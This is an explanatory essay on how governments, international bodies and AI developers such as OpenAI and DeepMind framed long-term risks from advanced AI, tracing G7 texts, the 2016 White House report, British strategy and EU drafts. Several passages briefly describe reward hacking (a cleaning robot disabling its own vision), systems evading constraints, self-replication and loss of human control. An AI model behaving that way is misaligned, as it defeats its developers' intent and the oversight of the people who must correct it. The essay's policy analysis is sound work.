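# How governments and AI developers have described long-term risks from advanced AI

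## What counts as a long-term risk from advanced AI, and how can official descriptions be compared?

Since the early 2010s, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), national governments and international organisations have published a growing number of documents, from blog posts to statutes, about the dangers of AI systems more capable than those already in use. Some of these dangers, such as unemployment and fraud, are existing problems on a larger scale. Others have little precedent. For example, an AI system might help an amateur make a biological weapon, or its owners might be unable to switch it off. Some authors think such dangers could lead to human extinction. The documents share a few terms, above all "safety", but often use them to mean different things.

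Official descriptions of long-term AI risk come from AI developers, states and international bodies. AI developers, also called labs, train the most capable general models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. States can fund, ban and legislate, but international bodies such as the United Nations or the Group of Seven (G7) mostly cannot. Their members negotiate a text, which each may or may not carry out at home. The European Union falls between a state and an international body, since its members are states but it makes binding law.

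Most of the vocabulary comes from researchers and developers, who have never agreed on it. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, lists a dozen competing names for such systems, from "strong AI" to "highly capable foundation models". The two most important are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as a person across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of them. Officials often use the term "frontier AI" instead. It means the most capable general models at a given time, so the models it described in 2023 were ordinary by 2026.

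An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or damage that humanity may well survive. Laws that use the term define it with numerical thresholds, and researchers sometimes do too. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of large companies, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, and its failure is one way people might lose control.

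### Distant and extreme are different things

"Long-term risk" is the most troublesome of these terms because it can refer to both how distant a risk is and how extreme it is. Suppose a labour ministry warns that AI will gradually take over office jobs during the next thirty years, and a developer warns that the model it plans to release next month could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The ministry's risk is distant but not extreme, and the developer's is the reverse. Yet most people who write about AI would call the pathogen a long-term risk and treat the loss of office jobs as a matter of labour policy.

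Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" to refer to four different things: how capable the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Even a single author could switch between them. One definition they quote defines "near-term" by time, as issues society is "grappling with today", but "long-term" by technology, as issues that arise when AI is much more advanced. They suggest that discussion of the "long term" may have begun with superintelligence and then spread to anything with large and lasting consequences.

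That history probably explains why "long-term" came to mean "extreme". While most people in the field expected very capable AI to be decades away, the gravest risks were also the most distant, so one word could describe both. Expectations have since changed, but the word is still used. In a survey that accompanied the study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over only five years, from 2025 to 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 a better than one in ten chance of a catastrophic outcome in that period if business went on as usual, though these are expert judgements about things that mostly have no track record.

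This confusion has misdirected real arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited surveys in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. A minister who answers a warning about extinction with "that is decades off" makes the same mistake. People can also wrongly assume that a present technology has only short-term effects, when today's biased algorithms could entrench inequality for generations.

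A workable definition of a long-term risk is a severe and hard-to-reverse harm that an author expects from AI more capable than today's, whether soon or far in the future.

### Four questions and five kinds of response

Official descriptions of long-term risk can be compared by how they frame it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes frames, a term from sociology, as schemas through which people interpret the world and act in it, and notes that in unsettled times people compete to get their own frame accepted. Official documents need only a narrower definition, in which framing is how an author defines a problem, names its cause, judges it and proposes a remedy. This leads to four questions about any text: what harm the author fears, what would cause it, by when it could occur and what remedy the author proposes.

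The cause a government names for a risk affects which policies it favors. Suppose two governments both fear a million deaths. If one blames terrorists who misuse a model, it will want to restrict who can use the model or keep dangerous knowledge out of it. If the other blames a model that escapes human control, keeping terrorists away won't help. It may instead want proof of alignment before anyone trains the next system, or pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging development so that safeguards can keep up. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and found that deciding whom to hold responsible was one of their main difficulties in making sense of AI. Officials have the same difficulty and often avoid it by not saying who is responsible.

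Then there is what the author did about it. Five kinds of response cover most cases:

- a statement, such as a communiqué or a chief executive's speech;
- a commissioned study;
- a standing body with staff and a budget, such as an AI safety institute, the usual name for a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks;
- a published voluntary commitment, such as a frontier safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does on finding them (the level of ability that triggers extra safeguards is a capability threshold);
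- a legal duty, such as those in the EU's AI Act for models that carry "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

This scheme was made for this comparison. No government or company sorts its own actions this way, and other people would draw the lines elsewhere. The responses are ordered roughly by how hard they are to undo. The order is a poor guide to their effect, because a well-funded institute may change more than a law that requires only paperwork.

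The scheme also cannot show what anyone privately thinks. Diplomats write for other diplomats, and companies write with investors and lawyers in mind. Saeri and colleagues, who searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of AI risk, caution that a company may manage a risk it never mentions, or mention a risk in order to look compliant. Their sample also excludes several leading AI developers because their shares do not trade publicly. Of the general-purpose AI developers it includes, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment. Those percentages could equally reflect what the firms worry about or what their lawyers think belongs in an annual report. A statement written for diplomacy or for investors is therefore weak evidence of belief, though it is good evidence of what a government or company was willing to endorse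 publicly.

### A trial on the G7, 1982 to 2026

The G7 is a convenient test case, with texts on AI that go back more than forty years. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders meet once a year under a rotating presidency, and their ministers meet in between. The group cannot legislate and has no permanent staff, so most of what it produces is the weakest kind of response.

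The term AI first appears in the G7's documents in a report that the French president, François Mitterrand, gave to the Versailles summit. One part, now titled *Proposals for a Concerted Development of the World Economy* (G7, 1982), lists AI between electronics and space among the fields that needed heavy initial investment. In another part, *Mankind's Vital Spirit Propels It towards New Fields of Development* (G7, 1982), Mitterrand expected the technological revolution to have a "positive or dangerous effect on unemployment, inflation and growth", depending on how well people managed it. The harm he described was economic, and he presented AI as part of the remedy. According to Kraus's history of the group's AI documents, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025), the term then almost disappeared from them until 2016.

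In 2016, Japan hosted the G7 ministers responsible for communications technology at Takamatsu and wanted common rules for AI research. Two weeks earlier, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that some experts expected AI to surpass the human brain by 2045, and that more and more people wanted systems to stop it from running out of control and harming humans. Japan's handout for the meeting, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposed Principles in "AI R&D Guideline"*, contained eight principles, including that humans must be able to control networked AI and that AI should not endanger anyone's life or body. The Japan Times (2016) reported that Sanae Takaichi, the minister who chaired the meeting, won general support for further discussion.

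The joint declaration does not include the eight principles. In it, the G7 (2016) ministers listed AI with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics as technologies whose research they wished to encourage, and promised to take account of "broader societal and economic implications". At the closing press conference, Takaichi remarked that people said AI would match human intelligence "some day", and she called again for principles. The transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), shows that the British, EU, Italian, American and German delegates who gave their impressions next talked about connectivity and the free flow of data, and did not mention AI. The host had considered human control of AI, but someone who read only the declaration would conclude that nobody at the G7 had done so in 2016.

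Two years later, the G7 leaders issued their first joint vision on the subject, the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The word "safety" appears in it three times, listed once with assurance and data quality, once with liability and gender bias, and once with transparency. The leaders worried about privacy, prejudice and people whose skills would go out of date. They asked for guidance on human intervention in AI decisions, but they named no catastrophe, and their remedies were investment, training and encouragement to industry. A search for "safety" would wrongly flag this document as an early sign of concern about advanced AI.

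The large change came in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Japan again held the G7 presidency. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven voluntary actions for developers, beginning with tests for risk before and after release. It lists seven risks, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, followed by offensive hacking. The fourth, which is unusual, is the risk from "models of making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The list also includes discrimination and disinformation, and ends with a chain reaction that could harm "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

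Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, seems to overstate the code when it reads the warnings about self-replication and weapons as a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI might threaten humanity as nuclear war does. Self-replication is a standard part of accounts of how people could lose control of AI, but the drafters did not explain what they feared from it, gave no date, and asked only that developers "devote attention" to it "as appropriate". The largest harm for which they gave a scale was harm to a city. The code also borrowed much from the firms it was meant to guide. Kraus quotes Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI at the time, as saying it was "built heavily upon" promises that leading AI companies had already made to President Biden. The line about self-replication therefore shows little more than that by 2023 none of the seven governments that signed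 the code objected to naming this risk in public, though that is a real change from 2016.

The code also went further than the group's other responses, because developers could endorse it and report on how they followed it. The OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, later built a reporting system based on the code. Saeri and colleagues describe that system as voluntary, self-attested and unverified.

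In June 2025 the G7 (2025) leaders met at Kananaskis in Canada and issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* that never uses the word "safety". "Safe" appears once, in the title of a plan from the year before. Where that plan had "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the leaders now wrote "secure, responsible, and trustworthy". The harms they named were strain on power grids and the exclusion of poorer countries, and their remedy was faster adoption. Kraus treats the statement as one instance of a wider retreat from the language of safety that year, and is plainly right about the emphasis. Yet the leaders did not repudiate anything. In an annex on helping small businesses use AI, they promised to raise awareness of the reporting system for the Hiroshima code. The G7 was therefore still promoting the code, including the code's warning about self-replicating models, although the statement itself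 omits that warning.

Counting words is an even less reliable way to compare the texts of 2026. *G7 France*, a volume on that year's summit at Évian, predicted that the French presidency would concentrate on "improving AI safety". When the G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, they put "Promoting Secure AI" first among their priorities. They acknowledged that "malicious actors" might misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Nuclear weapons, which were on the list in 2023, were no longer included. Their closest reference to loss of control was the phrase "design flaws", and they used the word "safety" only when discussing children online. Yet the British government posted the G7 (2026) declaration on its website with a four-line summary that begins with "AI safety". British officials evidently thought that "secure AI" and "AI safety"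 meant the same commitment, or wanted their own public to think so.

The same declaration offers some evidence of how such wording is negotiated. CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, reported that AI's energy use had been a point of disagreement with the United States, and that the final text addressed it only as a matter of consumption. The published passage on energy still contains two stray closing brackets, presumably left over from a draft, since negotiators put brackets around words they have not yet agreed on.

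Euronews (2026) described AI as taking "centre stage" at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working session, which had never happened before, according to Bitter (2026) in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. They discussed access to the most advanced models, cyberterrorism and national security. Days earlier, the American government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models on national security grounds, and Anthropic had shut them down worldwide. Little of this appears in the documents the leaders signed. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted nine documents from the summit, and none was specifically about AI. The first six covered subjects such as cancer, Ebola and smuggling, and the other three covered growth, minerals and children online.

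The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) addresses frontier AI in one paragraph. Citing the "rapid advancement" of the models, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and "potential risks", and asked a group of cyber experts to share information. The statement uses the word "safety" only once, in the phrase "social safety nets".

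Counting that one word would therefore suggest a little concern in 2018, a great deal in 2023, none in 2025 and almost none in 2026. Applying the four questions gives a different history. In May 2026 the ministers feared mostly the same weapons as in 2023, while the leaders' concerns had shifted to banks and hackers. Loss of control appeared in the host's handout in 2016 and, indirectly, in one line of the Hiroshima code. None of the agreed texts answers the question "by when". The only related indications of timing are a newspaper's 2045 and Takaichi's "some day".

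## What did governments and international bodies say before 2023?

In October 2016, the US government discussed human extinction in an official report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Less than six months earlier, the G7's technology ministers had left human control of AI out of their declaration at Takamatsu. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. White House staff had helped run five public workshops that year and had received 161 written replies to a call for comments.

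Most of the report concerns drones, self-driving cars, research budgets and biased software. On one page, the officials explained how an AI might design a more intelligent AI, which would design an even more intelligent one, until machines were far more intelligent than people. This old idea in the field is called the "intelligence explosion". If such machines controlled enough critical systems, the officials wrote, humans might be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

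The report called this a "dystopian vision" and did not adopt it as a forecast. It described the idea as a staple of science fiction that some "influential industry leaders" had recently taken up. It also presented the more hopeful view of many researchers, who expected machines to work as helpers and teammates. In a footnote, it expressed doubt that an intelligence explosion was likely, or even possible. It said General AI, its term for AGI, was at least decades away. In the covering letter, Obama's science adviser John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match human intelligence broadly within 20 years, or before 2036.

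The letter's claim that general AI was very unlikely by 2036 is firmer than the evidence in the report supports. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040, and people who believe that do not usually think it very unlikely four years earlier. The council also cited a review of technology forecasts, which found that those reaching more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. The officials used this sort of record to warn against optimism about AI, and they had good examples, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, when it took forty years. But the same record also casts doubt on a forecast that general AI will not arrive for twenty years.

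### Would the right policies be the same either way?

The council concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its officials did not rest this on the fears being foolish. They argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were well founded. Spelled out, the argument has four premises, and the officials never quite stated the last one:

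1. General AI is decades away.
2. The best way to prepare for extreme risks is to tackle the milder ones that already exist, in security, privacy and safety, while funding some research on longer-term capabilities.
3. The government has good reasons to do these things anyway.
4. If general AI does come closer, the government will notice in time to change course.

The argument is convenient because nobody has to settle how likely a catastrophe is if the same course of action is best whether or not the danger is real. It also pleased some of the people who were most worried. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, called the outcome "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

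The second premise has some support, because some researchers who worked on ordinary robots in 2016 were also working on superintelligence. Several workshop speakers pointed officials to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper whose running example was a cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the same flaw in a far more capable system could be disastrous. In its reply to the White House, Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed four research topics for addressing long-term concerns. Two of them, reward hacking and how to oversee a system when people can check its work only occasionally, were also among the problems listed in the paper.

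Other work on current AI systems is of little use against long-term risks. A privacy rule, for example, does nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. Even testing helps only partly. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one workshop that the most effective safeguard at the time was to list many possible bad outcomes and test for each. That is sensible advice for photo-captioning software, which had labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla", because developers can correct such a system after it fails. Andrew Critch of MIRI, in his reply, worried about systems powerful enough to find "creative" ways around their constraints, which nobody would have thought to list. He wanted researchers to develop a theory of such machines before anyone built one.

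A government that shared Critch's fears would have paid for much more of that theory than one that thought them baseless. The council's officials favored some research of this kind, but the right amount depends on how likely the danger is, and their argument was supposed to make that question unnecessary. The report also says that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they can be confident that it is safe and controllable. That principle would apply fully to long-term risks if anyone enforced it, but the officials did not turn it into a recommendation. They asked professional societies to keep working toward a mature field of "AI safety engineering".

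The fourth premise is the weakest, and President Obama stated it more openly than the council had. In a *Wired* interview that MIRI quotes, he said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He thought it somewhat prudent to have benchmarks that would show general AI developing. If it arrived in three or five decades, he said, later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out".

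If it takes fifteen years to learn how to control a general AI system and train the people who will inspect it, and clear signs of its approach appear only five years before it does, a government that waits for those signs will start ten years late. A government that believed the fears would have started at once, so the two governments would not have the same policies. Waiting is harmless only if the signs appear before preparation needs to begin, so the argument for waiting works only if general AI approaches slowly and visibly.

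To get advance warning, the officials devoted three of their 23 recommendations to milestones. They recommended that a subcommittee keep a list of them and report to senior officials, that the government watch progress abroad, and that companies say when they expected to reach one. The researchers they consulted suggested several signs to look for. One was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Another was a single method that could do work that had previously needed several. A third was a program that, having learned to translate English into Spanish, could learn Chinese-to-French translation or Russian poetry much more quickly.

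By the end of 2022, ChatGPT could translate between these languages and write the poetry using one general method, but no robot could clean a house as a person does. Two of the three warning signs on the list had therefore appeared, and the list included no instructions about what to do next. The council had instead foreseen that competition might make commercial labs more secretive and their progress harder to follow.

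The administration left office three months after publishing the report, but part of its research agenda continued under the next president. The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems" as one of eight strategies, though this falls far short of an early-warning system.

Baum (2016) shared much of the council's reasoning but reached a more demanding conclusion. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* a week earlier, he argued that stronger links between governments and AI experts would help with both near and distant threats. He noted that governments had little capacity to make AI policy, partly because companies paid experts so well. Instead of debating which threat was more serious, he wrote, "we can, and should, tackle both". Two months later, the White House's follow-up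 on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans whom automation would harm.

### Did American officials ignore catastrophe?

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that US government documents, "e.g. from 2016", never mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, uses this to support his larger claim that AI companies later promoted talk of extinction to distract politicians from existing harms.

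The council's report contradicts this, since it mentions human extinction, which is much worse than societal collapse. Kayser-Bril's claim is partly defensible because he refers to the "list of risks", whereas the passage on extinction is in a survey of the state of the technology, well before the chapter on safety, and is not in the executive summary. He may also have been thinking of the December report, which is about jobs. But he overstates the case when he writes that, until a few years ago, "AI risks" meant "actual, proven risks" to policymakers. The American officials knew about the extreme risk, described it accurately and decided not to base policy on it. His own organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes a milder position in a 2025 paper, accepting that long-term risks deserve serious attention but objecting to the "outsized attention" that AGI and superintelligence receive.

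### Britain takes AGI "seriously"

In September 2021 the UK government took the opposite view of how much official attention such fears deserved. Its *National AI Strategy* (2021) said that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The strategy conceded that AGI might sound like science fiction and that past promises about AI had always remained "about 20 years away". But it pointed out that concern about AGI was not confined to the fringes of the field, and linked to Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell's reply to Oren Etzioni. It gave no date for AGI, and said the government's "first focus" was on systems that already existed.

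The strategy attaches several actions to this concern. The government promised to:

- set up "horizon scanning" within six months, to make officials more aware of AI safety;
- have the Office for AI, its AI policy team, coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across departments, which would include a look at the government's own technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure;
- work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks, a task for the next year and beyond;
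- monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly;
- use the National Security and Investment Act, under which ministers can block company takeovers, against "a small number of potentially concerning actors";
- treat both narrow and more general AI as "a top-level security issue".

None of these actions obliges an AI developer to test a model or report a danger, and ministers gave no budget for them. Under the previous section's scheme, the British response was a statement and a promise of studies. The long-term passages fill perhaps two pages of a document mainly about making Britain "a global AI superpower" with the "most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world".

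Like the American report, the British list called for monitoring progress, supporting research and building up expertise. The British government took the fears seriously and the American one had set them aside, yet they chose much the same policies, which the White House officials could fairly have cited as evidence for their argument. A less flattering explanation is that British ministers could write the word "seriously" in 2021 without spending money or passing a law. The one real difference is that British ministers gave a particular office the job of assessing the extreme risks directly, while the American officials had asked for milestones to be monitored and otherwise trusted that work on milder risks would be preparation enough.

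The UK Parliament had been less interested in long-term risks. In October 2016 the House of Commons science committee reported that it was too soon for sector-wide rules on AI, and asked for a standing commission to study the social, ethical and legal questions. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed five principles for an AI code, including that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. But the committee thought that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". The government agreed, and in 2021 it still defended regulating AI sector by sector, though it had begun to ask whether this was adequate.

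### Warnings that shrank in drafting

In Europe, the strongest language appeared in drafts. In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on robotics. She wrote in a recital that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and that if people did not prepare, this could threaten their ability to control what they had made and even the survival of the species. In the version Parliament adopted in February 2017, members kept a great deal about liability for accidents but removed the warnings about control and survival. They also dropped the estimate of a few decades, stating instead that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

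The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) had a similar dispute in 2018 and 2019, and left a better record of it. Its *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) gives three examples under the heading "Potential longer-term concerns": artificial consciousness, machines that form and act on their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. A footnote on self-improving AGI explains that even if designers carefully build human values into a system, nothing ensures that the values will last as each generation of the system develops a more powerful successor.

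The European experts called such scenarios speculative. They thought the probability might be very low but the harm very high, and that the size of the harm was itself a reason for Europe to keep the scenarios under consideration and spend money to reduce the uncertainty. The White House officials, by contrast, thought the size of the possible catastrophe hardly mattered, because the policies would be the same in any case.

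The passage on long-term concerns in the EU expert group's draft guidelines begins with a warning that it had been "highly controversial" within the group and that members had not agreed on how concerning the issues were. The group asked the public for views, and the European Commission had received over 500 comments on the whole draft by February 2019. Little of the passage was left in the final guidelines, published that April. A footnote mentions AGI and superintelligence as concerns that some people hold and many others consider unrealistic.

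One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wrote in a German newspaper that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks "has been destroyed". Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish academic who had worked with Metzinger on text that was later dropped, quotes this with approval, along with Metzinger's explanation that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time" and delay regulation (Haggstrom 2019). In an extract reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the result "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also calls it the best in the world on the subject. In *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) blamed "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" for the dismissal of artificial consciousness in 2019.

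Metzinger's account deserves weight because he took part in the discussions, but he was also on the losing side. He wrote that the substance on concrete applications and case studies had gone too, not just the material on the far future. That fits his theory about industry fairly well, since companies have more to lose from a ban on a product they sell than from a paragraph about self-improving AGI. The loss of the long-term passage may have a simpler explanation, since a group of 52 people who need a common text will tend to drop whatever many of them find unrealistic, with or without lobbyists. The European Commission was promoting AI's benefits. Its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), issued on the same day as the guidelines, opens with better healthcare, lower energy use and safer cars.

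Texts that dozens of governments had to agree on contain even less about extreme risks. The OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries endorsed in May 2019, call for systems that are robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, but they do not discuss superintelligence. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. They opposed mass surveillance and social scoring, and agreed that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to machines. In a passage about the long term, they raised the concern that AI might unsettle people's sense of their own experience and agency, which is unrelated to extinction.

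Congress created the US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) to advise on AI and defence. The first two principles in its *First Quarter Recommendations* are that global leadership in AI is "a national security priority" and that adopting AI for defence is "an urgent national imperative". The commission's final report, published in March 2021, briefly asked the government to monitor progress toward more general AI and keep such systems aligned with American goals and values. But the commission's main message was that the United States might lose its lead to China. The remedy for that danger is to build AI faster, which is close to the opposite of what someone worried about loss of control would recommend.

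### Why nearer problems came first

Officials could find the victims of unfair software. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published evidence that a risk-scoring tool used by some American judges was racially biased. An official who wanted to act could identify the product, the courts and the defendants, whereas nobody could inspect a superintelligence. Existing institutions also had authority over the nearer problems, while no agency anywhere was responsible for preventing human extinction by machines. American transport regulators already had power over cars and drones, British regulators each had a sector, and EU institutions could derive rules for AI from rights in the union's treaties.

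Governments also wanted more AI, and sooner. Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told a workshop in 2016 that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. In 2021, British ministers boasted that their country ranked third in the world for private investment in AI companies. A government can discuss risks such as bias and privacy without questioning this ambition, because a fairer product can still be sold and more people may trust it.

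Most of the expert advice was sceptical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery added that such systems were decades away and might never exist. Companies' replies varied more. In the survey that the council cited, however, 80% of researchers thought that general AI would come eventually, and most expected it to surpass human intelligence in time. The field's message to officials was closer to "not soon" than to "not possible", but a busy department could easily have treated the two as the same.

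Given what officials knew in 2016, it was reasonable to put existing harms first. To write detailed rules for superintelligence, they would have had to guess how it would work, and they would probably have guessed wrong. The council believed that each application of AI needed its own methods, so a law based on that view would have been a poor fit for the language models of the next decade. Officials also have limited time. As late as September 2023, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, urged leaders to concentrate on AI's "more evolutionary problems" because claims of imminent superintelligence were "speculative and technically disputed".

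None of this excuses how little governments prepared. They could have hired a few dozen specialists and funded several research groups on the control of advanced systems for a small fraction of the $1.1 billion that the US government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. The council's own argument implies that both would have been worth having even if general AI had taken another fifty years. Yet when British ministers announced in 2021 that they took the risk of AGI seriously, the tasks they set included evaluating how much technical expertise their government had.

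## What did AI developers say before 2023, and what did they set up?

In an interview, Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Legg had co-founded DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI, with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates the interview to 2011, a year after the company was formed and ten years before British ministers announced that they took the risk of AGI seriously.

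Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. He put the chance that badly made AI would wipe people out within about a year of reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He wanted much more money spent on the problem, but thought the main obstacle was cultural, because researchers would ignore it until they expected such machines in their own lifetimes. He also worried that by the time they stopped ignoring it, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

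When the interviewer asked what would warn him that human-level AI was less than five years away, Legg described a machine that could learn a wide range of games from raw video and audio, and apply what it understood from one game to another. He was trying to build something close to this himself, and DeepMind then became known for a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen.

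Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Press reports said Google had agreed, as part of the deal, to set up an AI ethics board. A Google spokeswoman confirmed the purchase to the news agency AFP and said Google was "not commenting beyond that for now", according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Google never published a list of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board ever overruled anyone.

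### A letter for believers and doubters

A year later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new American non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter on AI. Its signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, DeepMind's founders, Google's research director Peter Norvig and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. More than 150 people signed at first, including Oren Etzioni, who later disputed Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence.

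Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated the letter, wanted to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the press was maligning their field. The resulting letter was mild and four paragraphs long. The signatories hoped that AI might end disease and poverty, and called for research on how to gain such benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". They wrote that AI systems must "do what we want them to do".

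Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey listed the research in a twelve-page companion document. Some of it would check whether engineers had built a system correctly, and some whether they had built the right system. Other work would address security against attackers and control, which they explained as whether people could still fix a system they had built wrong. Near the end, they quoted Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, on the possibility of people one day losing control of superintelligent machines.

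A signature on this letter is poor evidence that the signatory expected a catastrophe, since Etzioni signed it and did not expect one. The letter is better evidence that the field could agree in 2015 on research as a remedy. It did not call for a law or a regulator.

### "Someone other than Google"

Some of the people who were most worried also wanted to influence who developed AI first. Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in an email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's later plans to restructure as a business, quotes the email.

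OpenAI (2015) was gentler in public. Its founding announcement, in December 2015, described a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges and Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Its founders wrote that human-level AI could do society immense good, or immense damage "if built or used incorrectly". They declined to predict when it would come, but they wanted there to be a leading research institution by then that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and they hoped OpenAI would become that institution.

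In the original announcement, OpenAI's founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the announcement at the time, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both include this phrase. The version on OpenAI's website now ends at "as possible", without "safely", the only limit the founders had put on their wish to give AI to everybody. An editor may have been fixing an awkward phrase.

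On an early page about its mission, OpenAI promised never to keep research private for private gain, but said it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

### What industry told the White House in 2016

The replies to the 2016 White House consultation show what opinion was like roughly six months after OpenAI's launch. OSTP, the White House science office, published them in full.

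Ian Goodfellow answered for OpenAI, with help from colleagues and from Jack Clark, then a Bloomberg reporter and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that "over the very long term" it would be important to build systems aligned with their users' values, and that public money could help researchers start before serious problems occurred. They also expected criminals and armies to use AI to do harm.

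OpenAI's most alarming forecast was that AI would make most people "permanently unemployable". It expected many of the changes to be sudden, so it said the government should plan for mass unemployment as it plans for natural disasters. OpenAI ended by warning that if other countries edged ahead of the United States in AI, "it'll enable them to out-smart us", and gave China's industrial plans as an example. This gave the government a reason to hurry, in the same reply in which OpenAI asked it to fund alignment research.

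X, the experimental laboratory owned by Google's parent company, treated safety as an ordinary engineering problem. Its reply endorsed the list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Google researchers had helped write. Besides reward hacking and oversight, the list covered systems that damage their surroundings while pursuing a goal, take dangerous risks while learning, or fail when conditions differ from those in training. X did not mention superintelligence, and it asked officials to avoid "early and prescriptive rules".

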